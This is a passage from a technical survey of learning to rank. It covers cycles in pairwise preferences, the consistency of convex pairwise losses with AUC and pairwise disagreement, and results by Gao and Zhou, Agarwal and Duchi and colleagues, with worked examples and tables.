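The labels can be noisy and depend on each other in any way. But the derivation above gives each item a value $a_i$, so the true preferences, averaged over the noise, cannot form a cycle, and any cycle in the predicted preferences must come from the classifier's errors.

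With several grades of relevance, the same algebra works if the penalty for misordering a pair is the difference between the two grades, and Balcan and colleagues' factor of two still holds. If every misordered pair carries the same penalty, Ailon and Mohri prove that QuickSort's expected loss is at most twice the classifier's, but they prove no bound on excess loss. If the true order is A, B, C and the classifier's only mistake is to put C before A, QuickSort makes 4/3 mistakes on average. Ailon and Mohri thought a factor of 1.5 might be possible.

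The bounds on excess loss also require the classifier to take the whole list as input, since the best order of two items can depend on the other items. Otherwise, the average preference between two items must be assumed to be the same in every list that contains both. Ailon and Mohri find this assumption plausible when people compare pairs, but unnatural for the AUC, because the weight $1/N$ changes with the rest of the list.

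Both guarantees assume a classifier with a small excess error but do not specify the surrogate loss used to train it. We can choose the loss using the binary theory from an earlier section if the classifier can give each pair its own value. With the logistic loss, for example, an excess risk of 0.005 on mixed pairs limits the excess AUC loss to 0.20 when we rank by wins, and to 0.10 on average with QuickSort.

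### When the majority preferences form a cycle

A group's preferences can form a cycle even if each person's are consistent. Suppose 40% of users rank three pages A, B, C, 35% rank them C, A, B, and 25% rank them B, C, A. Then 75% prefer A to B, 65% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. A perfect pair classifier predicts the majority preference for each pair, so its predictions form a cycle even though its excess error is zero.

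The expected pairwise disagreement depends on which majority the ranking overrules:

| Ranking | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.20 |
| C, A, B | 1.30 |
| B, C, A | 1.50 |
| A, C, B | 1.50 |

QuickSort returns each of the first three rankings with probability 1/3. Its average disagreement is 1.33, so it has an excess of 0.13 even though the classifier has no excess. Counting wins gives a three-way tie. If we instead score each item by adding the shares of users who prefer it to each of the other two, A gets 1.15, C gets 0.95 and B gets 0.90. The resulting order, A, C, B, has an excess of 0.30.

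Finding the best ranking in such cases is NP-hard for long lists, as a later section explains, but several fast methods come within a constant factor of the lowest disagreement. In *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking*, Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra proved that sorting by share of wins comes within a factor of 5. This method is the same as the Borda count when the input is full rankings. They also constructed tournaments in which the ratio comes arbitrarily close to 5 under any tie-breaking rule. They report most of the other early results in the table. The last row is from Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy's *How to rank with few errors* (2006).

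| Method | Disagreement, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|
| Sorting by share of wins | at most 5 |
| QuickSort on the majority preferences | at most 5 on average (3 if each pair has a single outcome, as in sports) |
| QuickSort with pivots chosen by a linear program | at most 3 |
| Best randomized method known in 2006 | at most 2.5 on average |
| Polynomial-time approximation scheme | at most $1+\varepsilon$, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ |

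If the input consists of full rankings, simply choosing the best of them guarantees a factor of 2.

These factors multiply the whole disagreement, including the part that no ranking can avoid. In the three-page example, the worst ranking has a disagreement of 1.80, which is 1.5 times the minimum, so a factor of 2 or more does not rule out any ranking. An approximation scheme with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ would have to return A, B, C, but its running time can rise steeply as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

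An approximation factor also does not limit the number of mistakes against the true labels. Balcan and colleagues point out that a classifier can be right on every mixed pair while its answers for the relevant items form a cycle. The ranking that contradicts the fewest answers then makes no mistakes on mixed pairs, and neither does sorting by wins. An approximately optimal ranking may contradict a few more answers, possibly on mixed pairs.

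Two-stage methods can therefore succeed where a convex loss on item scores fails. With unrestricted pair predictions, minimizing the logistic loss recovers the shares 75%, 65% and 60%. These shares determine the pairwise disagreement of each of the six possible orders, and A, B, C has the least. Training is convex in the pair predictions, but each list needs $n(n-1)/2$ of them instead of $n$ scores. (A later section covers how many functions a convex method must learn for a given metric.) The hard part is now the ordering step, which must run again for every new list. Ten items have 3.6 million possible orders, so longer lists usually need an approximation.

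## Two classes of items and the area under the ROC curve, 2008–2015

In bipartite ranking, each item is either positive or negative and the target is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Majority preferences cannot form a cycle in this setting, as they can when people rank whole lists. Pairwise training with the logistic or exponential penalty is consistent here, and so is ordinary logistic regression, which uses no pairs.

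### Why the preferences cannot form a cycle

Return to the bank that ranks borrowers, where $\eta(x)$ is the probability that a borrower with features $x$ repays. Of two borrowers drawn independently, the first repays and the second defaults with probability $\eta(x)(1-\eta(x'))$, and the reverse happens with probability $\eta(x')(1-\eta(x))$. The net preference for the first borrower is the difference:

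$$\eta(x)\big(1-\eta(x')\big) - \eta(x')\big(1-\eta(x)\big) = \eta(x) - \eta(x').$$

Each borrower contributes one number to this difference. If A is preferred to B and B to C, then A must be preferred to C. Sorting by $\eta$ puts every pair in its better order, and so does sorting by any strictly increasing function of $\eta$, as Clémençon and colleagues noted. If $p$ is the share of positive items, a scoring function $f$ falls short of the best AUC by

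$$\frac{1}{2p(1-p)}\ \mathbb E\Big[\,\lvert\eta(X)-\eta(X')\rvert\,\big(\mathbf 1[\text{wrong order}] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[\text{tie}]\big)\Big].$$

The best possible AUC is $\tfrac12 + \mathbb E\lvert\eta(X)-\eta(X')\rvert / (4p(1-p))$, so it is high only if borrowers differ a lot in their chances of repaying.

Sorting by $\eta$ is also best at every cutoff. Uematsu and Lee (2011), in *On Theoretically Optimal Ranking Functions in Bipartite Ranking*, compare ranking to a statistical test of whether an item is positive. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the test that finds the most positives at a given false-positive rate uses the likelihood ratio $g_+(x)/g_-(x)$, where $g_+$ and $g_-$ are the densities of the features among positive and negative items. This ratio increases with $\eta$, so sorting by either gives the same order.

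The restriction to two classes matters because pairwise preferences can form a cycle when there are more grades. Suppose items A, B and C have independently drawn grades from 0 to 4, and every misordered pair incurs the same loss. A always gets a 2, B gets a 4 with probability 0.4 and otherwise a 1, and C gets a 3 with probability 0.55 and otherwise a 0. Then A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 67% of the time, and C beats A 55% of the time. *Ranking Data with Continuous Labels through Oriented Recursive Partitions* (2018) notes the related difficulty that, with more than two ordered classes, an optimal scoring function is not guaranteed to exist in general.

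The case of several binary labels per item is easier to handle. *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* (2025) shows that the best scoring function for a weighted sum of AUCs, one per label, sorts items by a weighted sum of the label probabilities. This fits the formula above, because a weighted sum of differences is still a difference between two numbers, each depending on only one item.

### Score differences that add up

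Under the logistic penalty, the best score difference for a pair taken alone is the log of the odds that the first item is the positive one:

$$\log\frac{\eta(x)(1-\eta(x'))}{\eta(x')(1-\eta(x))} = \log\frac{\eta(x)}{1-\eta(x)} - \log\frac{\eta(x')}{1-\eta(x')}.$$

The right side is again the difference between two numbers, one for each item. Scoring each item by its log-odds therefore minimizes the loss on all pairs at once, which no three scores could do in the "jaguar" mixture. The pairs here exactly satisfy RankNet's assumption that preference probabilities are logistic functions of score differences (the Bradley–Terry model in statistics).

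Suppose three equally common types of borrower have $\eta$ = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. When exactly one borrower in a pair repays, it is the type 2 borrower in 60% of pairs with type 1, and the type 3 borrower in 70% of pairs with type 2 and 78% of pairs with type 1. Scores of −0.41, 0 and 0.85 reproduce all three percentages. The exponential penalty gives half these scores, so the order is the same.

Because each pair reaches its own minimum, the bound from binary classification also applies here. For both penalties, the excess AUC loss is at most $\sqrt{2z}$, where $z$ is the excess pairwise risk. Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, state a bound of $\sqrt z$ for the exponential penalty, but this bound is too strong. If $\eta$ is spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55 and the scores are nearly tied in exactly the reverse order, the excess AUC loss is 0.067, while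 $\sqrt z$ is 0.058.

### How the hinge loss fails

Gao and Zhou proved that calibration on each pair is necessary but not sufficient for a pairwise loss to be consistent with AUC. The hinge loss is calibrated for binary classification, but Uematsu and Lee had already shown in their 2011 report that it can fail to be consistent with AUC.

For any two of the three borrower types, the expected hinge loss is lowest when the better type's score is exactly 1 higher. The three scores cannot all be 1 apart, so the table gives the expected loss for three compromises, leaving out constants that do not depend on the scores.

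| Scores of types 1, 2, 3 | Types 1 and 2 | Types 1 and 3 | Types 2 and 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 1.04 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 1.06 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 1.14 |

The minimum is at (0, 0, 1), where types 1 and 2 are tied although type 2 is more likely to repay. Lowering the score of type 1 by a small amount $t$ reduces the loss on types 1 and 2 by $0.10t$. Type 3 already leads type 1 by the required margin, so widening that lead does not reduce the loss when type 3 repays and type 1 defaults, but it adds $0.12t$ in the opposite case. The total loss therefore rises by $0.02t$. The tie lowers the AUC from 0.634 to 0.612, and more data from the same population will not remove the tie.

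The absolute loss $\lvert 1-u\rvert$ has a similar fault at the other end of the list. For types with $\eta$ = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, its optimal scores are 0, 1 and 1, so the top two types tie. Such ties do not arise when labels are deterministic, and Gao and Zhou show that the excess AUC loss is then at most the excess hinge risk.

### A condition that is enough

Gao and Zhou prove consistency for every penalty $\phi$ that is convex, differentiable everywhere and non-increasing, with $\phi'(0)<0$. The proof can be explained using the forces that RankNet exerts on scores.

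Suppose A has a higher $\eta$ than B, but its score is no higher. When each is paired with any third item Z, A is positive more often than B, and the upward force per case is at least as strong because A's score is no higher. A is also negative less often, and the downward force per case is no stronger. The net upward force from Z is therefore at least as large on A as on B. In the pair of A and B, the net force raises A and lowers B. At a minimum of a differentiable loss, the forces on every item cancel, which is impossible for both A and B here, so the minimizer must score A above B.

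Whether comparisons with a third item Z can put A and B in the wrong order depends on the preferences as well as on the loss. With only two classes, an item that is preferred to B also does better than B against every other item. In general preference data, most people may prefer A to B even though A does worse than B against Z. The loss terms that involve Z can then keep A's score below B's, even with a smooth convex penalty.

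The condition gives these results for common penalties:

| Penalty | Formula | Consistent with AUC? |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $e^{-u}$ | yes |
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-u})$ | yes |
| Squared hinge | $\max(0,1-u)^2$ | yes |
| Smoothed hinge | hinge with its kink rounded off between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$ | yes, for any $\varepsilon>0$ |
| Squared | $(1-u)^2$ | yes, though the condition does not cover it |
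| Hinge | $\max(0,1-u)$ | no |
| Absolute | $\lvert 1-u\rvert$ | no |

The squared penalty rises again beyond 1, so it needs its own calculation. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the average scores of positive and negative items, and let $r(x)$ be the probability that $x$ is positive after reweighting the classes to be equally common. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$f(x) = r(x)\,(\mu_-+1) + \big(1-r(x)\big)(\mu_+-1).$$

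At the minimum $\mu_+-\mu_-$ is less than 1, so $f$ increases with $r$, and therefore with $\eta$.

Rounding off the kink makes the hinge loss consistent in theory, but the smoothed loss may separate some scores only slightly. For the three borrower types, it scores type 2 above type 1 by $\tfrac43\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that gap is about 0.013, while type 3 leads by about 1, so a small training error could reverse the order of types 1 and 2.

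Gao and Zhou's proof also assumes that the risk of any scoring function that misorders a pair exceeds the minimum risk by at least some fixed positive amount. This holds when there are finitely many kinds of item, but it can fail with a continuum of items, because a function may misorder an arbitrarily small share of pairs. Uematsu and Lee prove, under the same conditions on $\phi$, that the minimizer orders almost all pairs correctly when items are continuous. For the logistic and exponential penalties, the $\sqrt{2z}$ bound covers both the finite and continuous cases.

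### Training without pairs

With unrestricted scores, logistic regression on single borrowers scores each one by the log-odds of repaying. The same scores minimize the pairwise logistic loss, which doesn't change when a constant is added to every score. With enough data, the bank could therefore have learned the same ranking without using pairs.

Minimizing the classification error directly is not enough to rank items well. Kotłowski, Dembczyński and Hüllermeier (2011) point out in *Bipartite Ranking through Minimization of Univariate Loss* that the best classifier needs to output only +1 or −1, so it can tie all items on the same side of $\eta = 1/2$. The single-item hinge loss has the same weakness, since its best scores are also +1 and −1.

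For the exponential penalty, the two routes coincide even on a finite sample. The pairwise loss factors into a sum over positive items and a sum over negative ones:

$$\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\ \sum_{j:\,y_j=-1} e^{-(f_i-f_j)} = \underbrace{\Big(\sum_{i:\,y_i=1} e^{-f_i}\Big)}_{P}\ \underbrace{\Big(\sum_{j:\,y_j=-1} e^{f_j}\Big)}_{N}.$$

AdaBoost, the classification method that RankBoost adapts, minimizes $P + N$. Adding a constant $c$ to all scores turns this into $Pe^{-c} + Ne^{c}$, whose minimum over $c$ is $2\sqrt{PN}$. For any class of models that allows a constant, minimizing the single-item loss therefore also minimizes the pairwise loss. Kotłowski and his co-authors use this expression to show that weighting the classes differently changes only the constant. Gao and Zhou prove that AdaBoost and RankBoost are equivalent in the limit of infinite data, with bounds in both directions. Rudin and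 Schapire had shown the equivalence for finite samples in 2009, assuming that both classes contribute equally to the loss.

### How good the probabilities must be

*Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (Agarwal, 2012) bounds the excess AUC loss for strongly proper losses, a broad class of single-item losses. A loss is proper if reporting the true probability $\eta$ minimizes its expected value. It is $\lambda$-strongly proper if reporting $\hat\eta$ instead raises the expected loss by at least $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\hat\eta-\eta)^2$. The constant $\lambda$ is 4 for the logistic and exponential losses, 8 for the squared loss and 1 for the spherical loss.

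The proof has three steps:

1. If $\hat\eta$ misorders or ties two items, its errors on them must together be at least as large as the gap between their true probabilities. With the formula for the excess AUC loss, this gives
$$\text{excess AUC loss} \le \frac{1}{p(1-p)}\,\mathbb E\,\lvert\hat\eta(X)-\eta(X)\rvert.$$
2. By Jensen's inequality, the average error is at most the square root of the average squared error.
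3. Strong properness limits the average squared error to $2/\lambda$ times the excess risk.

Together they give

$$\text{excess AUC loss} \;\le\; \frac{1}{p(1-p)}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\lambda}\,\big(R_\ell(f)-R_\ell^*\big)},$$

where $R_\ell$ is the single-item risk. The next table applies the bound to logistic regression.

| Share of positive items | Bound at an excess risk of 0.005 | Excess risk needed for a bound of 0.10 |
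|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.00125 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.00016 |
| 1% | 5.05 | 0.000002 |

Excess AUC loss is at most 1, so the bound of 5.05 gives no information. The dependence on class balance is partly real, though. Suppose half the items have $\eta = 0.02$, the other half have $\eta = 0$, and a model gives them all a probability of 0.01. Its excess logistic risk is only 0.007, but its AUC is 0.25 below the best. If the two values of $\eta$ are instead 0.75 and 0.25, and the model gives every item a probability of 0.5, its AUC is again 0.25 below the best, but its excess logistic risk is 0.131.

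Kotłowski and colleagues avoid the factor $1/(p(1-p))$ by weighting the classes so that each contributes half the total. The excess AUC loss is then at most twice the square root of the excess weighted logistic risk. Agarwal objects that these weights depend on the unknown $p$, and that the exact bound no longer holds once $p$ is estimated. Since $p$ is a single number, though, a large sample usually gives a good estimate. Agarwal also improves the exponent from 1/2 to almost 2/3 when the values of $\eta$ are not bunched together.

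*Consistent Multilabel Ranking through Univariate Losses* (2012) extends the single-item approach to ranking several labels of one input, which the next section covers.

### Restricted models and other targets

The choice between training on pairs and training on single items doesn't affect the final order when scores are unrestricted, but it can when the model restricts them, as real models do. Suppose 10% of borrowers default, and a simple model can use only one of two yes-or-no features to predict who will. It gives one score to borrowers with the feature and another to those without it. The table shows the lowest loss possible with each feature.

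| | Missed a payment | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| Share of defaulters with the feature | 30% | 80% |
| Share of other borrowers with it | 0% | 30% |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Logistic loss, single borrowers | **0.251** | 0.277 |
| The same, with equal weight for both classes | 0.576 | **0.561** |
| Logistic loss, pairs | 0.485 | **0.461** |
| Exponential loss, pairs | **0.700** | 0.747 |

Ordinary logistic regression selects the missed payment, while pairwise logistic training selects low income and gets the higher AUC. Logistic regression also selects low income when the classes are weighted equally. In an unrestricted model, class weights only shift the scores, but here they change which feature is selected. Pairwise training does not guarantee the higher AUC, since the pairwise exponential loss selects the feature with the lower one.

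A bank that can investigate only 3% of its borrowers might still prefer to rank them by missed payments rather than by low income. Exactly 3% of borrowers have missed a payment, and all of them default, compared with only 23% of those with low incomes. Menon and Williamson (2016), in *Bipartite Ranking*, treat accuracy at the top of the list as a separate target, "ranking the best". They design single-item losses that weight the two kinds of error unequally, and report results comparable to those of Rudin's p-norm push, a pairwise method for the same purpose. If the model could use both features freely, sorting by the probability of default would serve both this target and the area under the curve.

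Menon and Williamson start from functions that assign a value to each pair of items, and call such a function decomposable if it is a difference of two item scores. In bipartite ranking, the best pair function for the logistic loss is decomposable, which is why minimizing the loss over pairs gives the same order as minimizing it over single items. The best pair function for the hinge loss is not decomposable, so a model that scores items can't reproduce it. The same is true of the squared hinge loss, but the best item scores for that loss still put the items in the right order.

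Some tasks require more than a ranking. Adding a constant to every score leaves a pairwise loss unchanged, so a bank that trains a model on pairs of borrowers cannot tell from the scores whether a borrower's chance of default is 1% or 50%. To turn these scores into decisions, the bank must choose a threshold using labeled data. Logistic regression on individual borrowers estimates the probability directly.

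Experiments by Kotłowski and colleagues suggest that the choice between single-item and pairwise losses often matters little for the AUC. The team trained linear models with the single-item exponential and logistic losses and with the pairwise hinge loss. On artificial data with 50 features and either a linear or a nonlinear true rule, the average AUCs differed by at most about 0.01, even when 90% of the items were positive. On 11 real datasets, the pairwise hinge loss did best on seven, the logistic loss on three and the exponential loss on one, mostly by small margins. The largest difference was on Haberman, a dataset of surgery patients, where the pairwise hinge loss reached an AUC of 0.685 and the logistic loss 0.618.

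So an inconsistent loss performed best in most of the comparisons. This does not contradict the theory, which concerns unrestricted models and unlimited data. The experiments leave out the pairwise logistic loss, so they do not separate the effect of using pairs from the effect of the penalty. Agarwal left open which kinds of data favor pairs and which favor single items when both approaches lead to the same order.

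## The failure of convex pairwise losses with several items, 2010–2013

Pairwise training with the logistic loss finds the best order when items fall into two classes. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan showed in 2010 that, with general preference data, training with a convex pairwise loss can put three items in the wrong order no matter how much data there is, even when the best order is easy to find.

### Preference graphs and edge-consistency

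Duchi and colleagues represent each judgment as a preference graph, made of the weighted arrows from the first section. One judgment may cover all pairs or only one. Let $a_{ij}$ be the average of $Y_{ij}$ over all judgments on a query. Ignoring ties, the expected pairwise disagreement depends only on these averages:

$$\ell(s) = \sum_{i \ne j} a_{ij}\,\mathbf 1[s_i < s_j].$$

The average graph can have arrows in both directions between two items, and it can contain cycles although no single judgment does.

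A surrogate loss is edge-consistent if scores in a suboptimal order can never come arbitrarily close to the lowest surrogate risk. For every distribution $p$ over preference graphs, this requires

$$\inf_{s}\, \ell_\Phi(s,p) \;<\; \inf_{s \text{ in a suboptimal order}} \ell_\Phi(s,p).$$

Duchi and his co-authors proved that edge-consistency is equivalent to consistency when the lists have a maximum length. The proof that consistency implies edge-consistency is short. If the two sides are equal for some $p$, there is a sequence of wrongly ordered scores whose surrogate risk approaches the minimum. Since a list has finitely many orders, the disagreement of these scores stays at least a fixed amount above the best when all the data come from one query with that $p$. The loss is therefore not consistent. The proof of the converse uses the maximum length to show that the gap between the two sides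 cannot shrink to zero across distributions while the excess disagreement stays large.

To refute consistency, it is therefore enough to find one distribution for which the surrogate's minimizer has the wrong order.

### Hardness of finding the best order

The feedback arc set problem is to remove arrows of the smallest total weight from a directed graph so that no cycle remains. A ranking solves it if the arrows the ranking contradicts have the smallest possible total weight. Minimizing expected disagreement is therefore the same problem, which is NP-hard.

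Minimizing a convex function is usually easy. The time needed grows polynomially with the number of items and only logarithmically with the required accuracy. If a tractable convex loss were consistent for pairwise disagreement, we could solve any feedback arc set problem quickly: treat the weights as the probabilities of single comparisons, minimize the expected loss, and sort the scores. Most computer scientists doubt that such a shortcut exists. (A later section covers a proof that no convex loss at all is consistent for this target, which needs no assumption about computing time.)

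This argument matters only when the average preferences contain a cycle. Without a cycle, any order that follows all the arrows is optimal and easy to find. Duchi and colleagues therefore looked for a setting in which a reasonable method ought to succeed.

### The low-noise condition

For each pair, take the net preference $a_{ij}-a_{ji}$, and draw an arrow from $i$ to $j$ if it is positive. The result is the difference graph. The low-noise condition states that whenever the difference graph has arrows $i \to j$ and $j \to k$,

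$$a_{ik}-a_{ki} \;\ge\; (a_{ij}-a_{ji}) + (a_{jk}-a_{kj}).$$

The direct preference for $i$ over $k$ must be at least as strong as the preferences along the path between them. This rules out cycles, so the best order places the preferred item in each pair first.

The condition holds with equality if people rate every item and each preference is weighted by the difference between the two ratings, because the net preference is then the difference between two average ratings. In the "jaguar" mixture from the first section, these weights give the car maker's page B a net preference of 0.4 over the encyclopaedia article A, which is the sum of 0.2 for B over C and 0.2 for C over A. With unit weights, all three net preferences are 0.2, so the condition fails.

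The name "low noise" is slightly misleading because the condition does not limit how often people disagree. It can hold when almost 30% of pairwise comparisons contradict the majority, as in the next example, and it can fail when nobody disagrees.

### An example with four kinds of comparison

Suppose each judgment is a single comparison of two items, with these probabilities:

| Comparison | Probability |
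|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 0.25 |
| 2 over 3 | 0.05 |
| 1 over 3 | 0.50 |
| 3 over 1 | 0.20 |

The net preferences are 0.25 for item 1 over item 2, 0.05 for item 2 over item 3, and 0.30 for item 1 over item 3, so the low-noise condition holds with equality. The best order is 1, 2, 3. Its disagreement is 0.20, all from comparisons that favor item 3 over item 1.

At the minimum of the logistic loss, the RankNet forces on each item cancel, once each is multiplied by the probability of its comparison. For items 2 and 3 this gives

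$$\frac{0.05}{1+e^{s_2-s_3}} = \frac{0.25}{1+e^{s_1-s_2}}, \qquad \frac{0.20}{1+e^{s_3-s_1}} = \frac{0.05}{1+e^{s_2-s_3}} + \frac{0.50}{1+e^{s_1-s_3}},$$

with the upward forces on the left. Set $s_1 = 0$ and write $p = 1/(1+e^{-s_2})$ and $q = 1/(1+e^{-s_3})$. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $0.20(1-q) = 0.25p + 0.50q$, or $q = (0.20-0.25p)/0.70$. Solving this together with the first equation numerically gives $p = 0.134$ and $q = 0.238$, so the scores are about $(0, -1.87, -1.16)$.

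The resulting order is 1, 3, 2, although everyone who compared 2 with 3 preferred 2. Its disagreement is 0.25.

Item 2's losses to item 1 pull its score below item 3's. If item 2 had the same score as item 3, $-1.16$, those losses would push it down with a force of 0.25 × 0.238 = 0.059, while its wins over item 3 would push it up with a force of only 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. The forces balance, at 0.033 in each direction, only once item 2 has fallen below item 3. Item 3 also loses to item 1 on balance, but unlike item 2 it sometimes wins, and at the minimum those wins push it up with a force of 0.152.

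### Why a different convex penalty does not help

For a general convex penalty, let $g(u) = -\phi'(u)$ be the force per unit of weight, which never increases with $u$. Write $w_{12}$ for the weight of 1 over 2, and so on. Suppose the minimizer had the right order, $s_1 > s_2 > s_3$. The forces on items 2 and 1 would balance:

$$w_{12}\,g(s_1-s_2) = w_{23}\,g(s_2-s_3), \qquad w_{12}\,g(s_1-s_2) + w_{13}\,g(s_1-s_3) = w_{31}\,g(s_3-s_1).$$

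The difference $s_3-s_1$ is negative and $s_2-s_3$ is positive, so $g(s_3-s_1)$ is at least $g(s_2-s_3)$, which equals $(w_{12}/w_{23})\,g(s_1-s_2)$ by the first equation. Also, $g(s_1-s_3)$ is at most $g(s_1-s_2)$. Putting both into the second equation and dividing by $g(s_1-s_2)$, which must be positive for the forces to balance, gives

$$w_{23} \;\ge\; \frac{w_{12}\,w_{31}}{w_{12}+w_{13}}.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.067 and $w_{23}$ is 0.05, so the minimizer cannot have the correct order. The next table lists the minimizers for common penalties.

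| Penalty | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0 | −1.87 | −1.16 |
| Exponential | 0 | −1.10 | −0.59 |
| Squared, $(1-u)^2$ | 0 | −0.75 | −0.52 |
| Hinge | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Logistic with a margin of 1 | 0 | −2.59 | −1.88 |

The 2010 theorem covers losses of the form $\sum h(Y_{ij})\,\phi(s_i-s_j)$, where $\phi$ is convex and bounded below and $h$ is a continuous, increasing function with $h(0)=0$. The function $h$ lets a designer give strong preferences more or less influence, but it makes no difference in the example because every comparison has the same weight. Duchi and colleagues dropped several of the theorem's conditions in their 2013 paper.

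They also considered losses of the form $\sum \phi(s_i-s_j-h(Y_{ij}))$, where the margin $h(Y_{ij})$ between scores is larger when the preference is stronger. When all comparisons have the same weight, they all have the same margin $c$, and $\phi(u-c)$ is another convex function of $u$. These losses therefore fail too, as the last row of the table illustrates.

The mistake can also occur at the top of the list. If the preference for item 1 over item 2 has probability 0.05 and the preference for item 2 over item 3 has probability 0.25, the logistic loss ranks the items 2, 1, 3. In their conference talk, Duchi and colleagues attributed this to the steepness of convex penalties, which means that lowering item 1's score greatly reduces the loss on comparisons where item 3 was preferred to it.

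### Noise, sampling and cost

The example needs conflicting comparisons, since the logistic loss gives the right order when there are none. But the conflict can be small, because for any positive $w_{31}$ the inequality fails when $w_{23}$ is small enough.

The example also depends on how often people compare each pair. Only 5% of the comparisons are between items 2 and 3, while 70% are between items 1 and 3. If each pair made up a third of the comparisons, with the same shares of wins, the logistic scores would be 1.29, 0 and −1.29, which is the right order. With equal sampling, the logistic loss ranks items by their average share of wins (the Borda count), as a later section explains. This order is the best under the low-noise condition, though not in general.

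The mistake raises the disagreement only slightly here, from 0.20 to 0.25. For any four weights of this kind that add up to 1 and satisfy the low-noise condition, the logistic loss can add at most about 0.09. The increase is small because the mistake happens only when the reversed pair is rare, and a rare pair contributes little to the disagreement. However, a user who cares about that pair in particular would still get the wrong answer every time.

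### Sorting by net wins

Duchi and colleagues' remedy in 2010 was to replace the curved penalty on score differences with a straight line, and to put the curvature in a separate penalty on each score:

$$\Phi(s,Y) = \sum_{i \to j} Y_{ij}\,(s_j - s_i) + \nu \sum_i r(s_i).$$

Here $\nu$ is positive, and $r$ is strictly convex and grows faster than any linear function, such as $r(s)=s^2/2$. Without the second term, the loss could fall forever as the scores spread out, even in a wrong order. Setting the derivative of the conditional risk to zero gives

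$$\nu\, r'(s_i) = \sum_j (a_{ij}-a_{ji}).$$

Since $r'$ is increasing, minimizing the loss sorts items by their net wins, the total weight of their wins minus the total weight of their losses. In the four-comparison example, the net wins are 0.55 for item 1, −0.20 for item 2 and −0.35 for item 3, so the order is correct. The force from each comparison is now constant, so an upset of a high-scoring item no longer counts more than any other win.

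When the difference graph has no cycles, this loss finds the best order if and only if $i$ has more net wins than $k$ whenever the net preference favors $i$ over $k$. The low-noise condition guarantees this. If both $i$ and $k$ beat a third item $j$ on balance, the condition makes $i$'s net preference over $j$ larger than $k$'s. If $j$ beats both, the condition makes $k$'s net loss to $j$ larger than $i$'s. The remaining cases also favor $i$ or give a tie, and $i$'s net preference over $k$ makes $i$'s total strictly larger.

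The low-noise condition is sufficient but not necessary. If we move 0.05 of the probability in the example from "item 1 over item 3" to "item 2 over item 3", the condition fails, but net wins still give the right order.

The linear loss can also fail where the logistic loss succeeds. Suppose everyone ranks the items 1, 2, 3, and 10% of the comparisons put item 1 over item 2, 60% put item 2 over item 3, and 30% put item 1 over item 3. The items' net wins are 0.40, 0.50 and −0.90, so the linear loss ranks item 2 first because it is often compared with item 3, the weakest item. The logistic loss gives the right order because nobody disagrees.

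Duchi and his co-authors compared the losses on MovieLens, a set of 100,000 ratings from 1 to 5 that 943 users gave to 1,682 films. Each user was treated as a query. The training data were random pairs of films rated by the same user, weighted by the difference in ratings. All three methods fitted a linear model with features such as the film's age, genre and average rating. Each of the 15 runs used three fifths of the data for training, one fifth to choose the amount of regularization and one fifth for testing, with 40,000 test pairs. The table gives the average weighted disagreement on the test pairs, with standard errors in brackets.

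| Training pairs | Hinge | Logistic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.478 (0.008) | 0.479 (0.010) | 0.465 (0.006) |
| 40,000 | 0.477 (0.008) | 0.478 (0.010) | 0.464 (0.006) |
| 80,000 | 0.480 (0.007) | 0.478 (0.009) | 0.462 (0.005) |
| 120,000 | 0.477 (0.008) | 0.477 (0.009) | 0.463 (0.006) |
| 160,000 | 0.474 (0.007) | 0.474 (0.007) | 0.461 (0.004) |

The linear loss reduced the disagreement by about 3% and did best in all but one of the runs. The inconsistency theorem does not explain this advantage. One user's ratings never rank the same two films in both orders, so all three losses would find the right order for each user if scores were unrestricted. The difference must come from how the losses behave with a restricted model and a finite sample.

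### Averaging preferences before training

In the 2013 paper, Duchi and colleagues proposed combining the judgments on a query before computing the loss. If $\bar Y_{ij}$ is the average weight of $i$ over $j$, the loss becomes

$$\Phi(s,\bar Y) = \sum_{i,j} \max(\bar Y_{ij}-\bar Y_{ji},\,0)\ \phi(s_i-s_j).$$

Opposing preferences now cancel before the convex penalty is applied. In the limit, the weights in the four-comparison example are 0.25 for 1 over 2, 0.05 for 2 over 3, 0.30 for 1 over 3 and 0 for 3 over 1. The remaining preferences do not conflict, so the logistic loss gives the right order. It also does so for every other difference graph without cycles, so this loss does not need the low-noise condition.

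Averaging has to come before taking the maximum because the maximum is not linear. With one comparison at a time, nothing cancels and the loss is the ordinary pairwise loss. In the example, averaging four comparisons at a time lowers the expected weights for items 1 and 3 from 0.50 and 0.20 to 0.351 and 0.051, which is enough for the logistic loss to give the right order. The net-wins loss is linear in the preferences, so averaging them first does not change it.

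Duchi and colleagues average the loss over all groups of $k$ judgments on the same query. In their convergence theorem, $k$ can grow with the number of judgments $n$, but only more slowly than $\sqrt n$ when the class of models is fixed. The method needs repeated judgments, so it helps little with queries that only one person has typed.

The groups can produce relevance scores instead of average preferences. The scores can be chosen so that their differences fit the observed preferences by least squares, or they can be each item's share of wins. For clicks, the paper uses the same user model as ERR and divides each result's clicks by the number of times users looked at it. A consistent loss for a metric such as NDCG or ERR can then use these scores, but the designer has to decide whether they represent people's preferences well.

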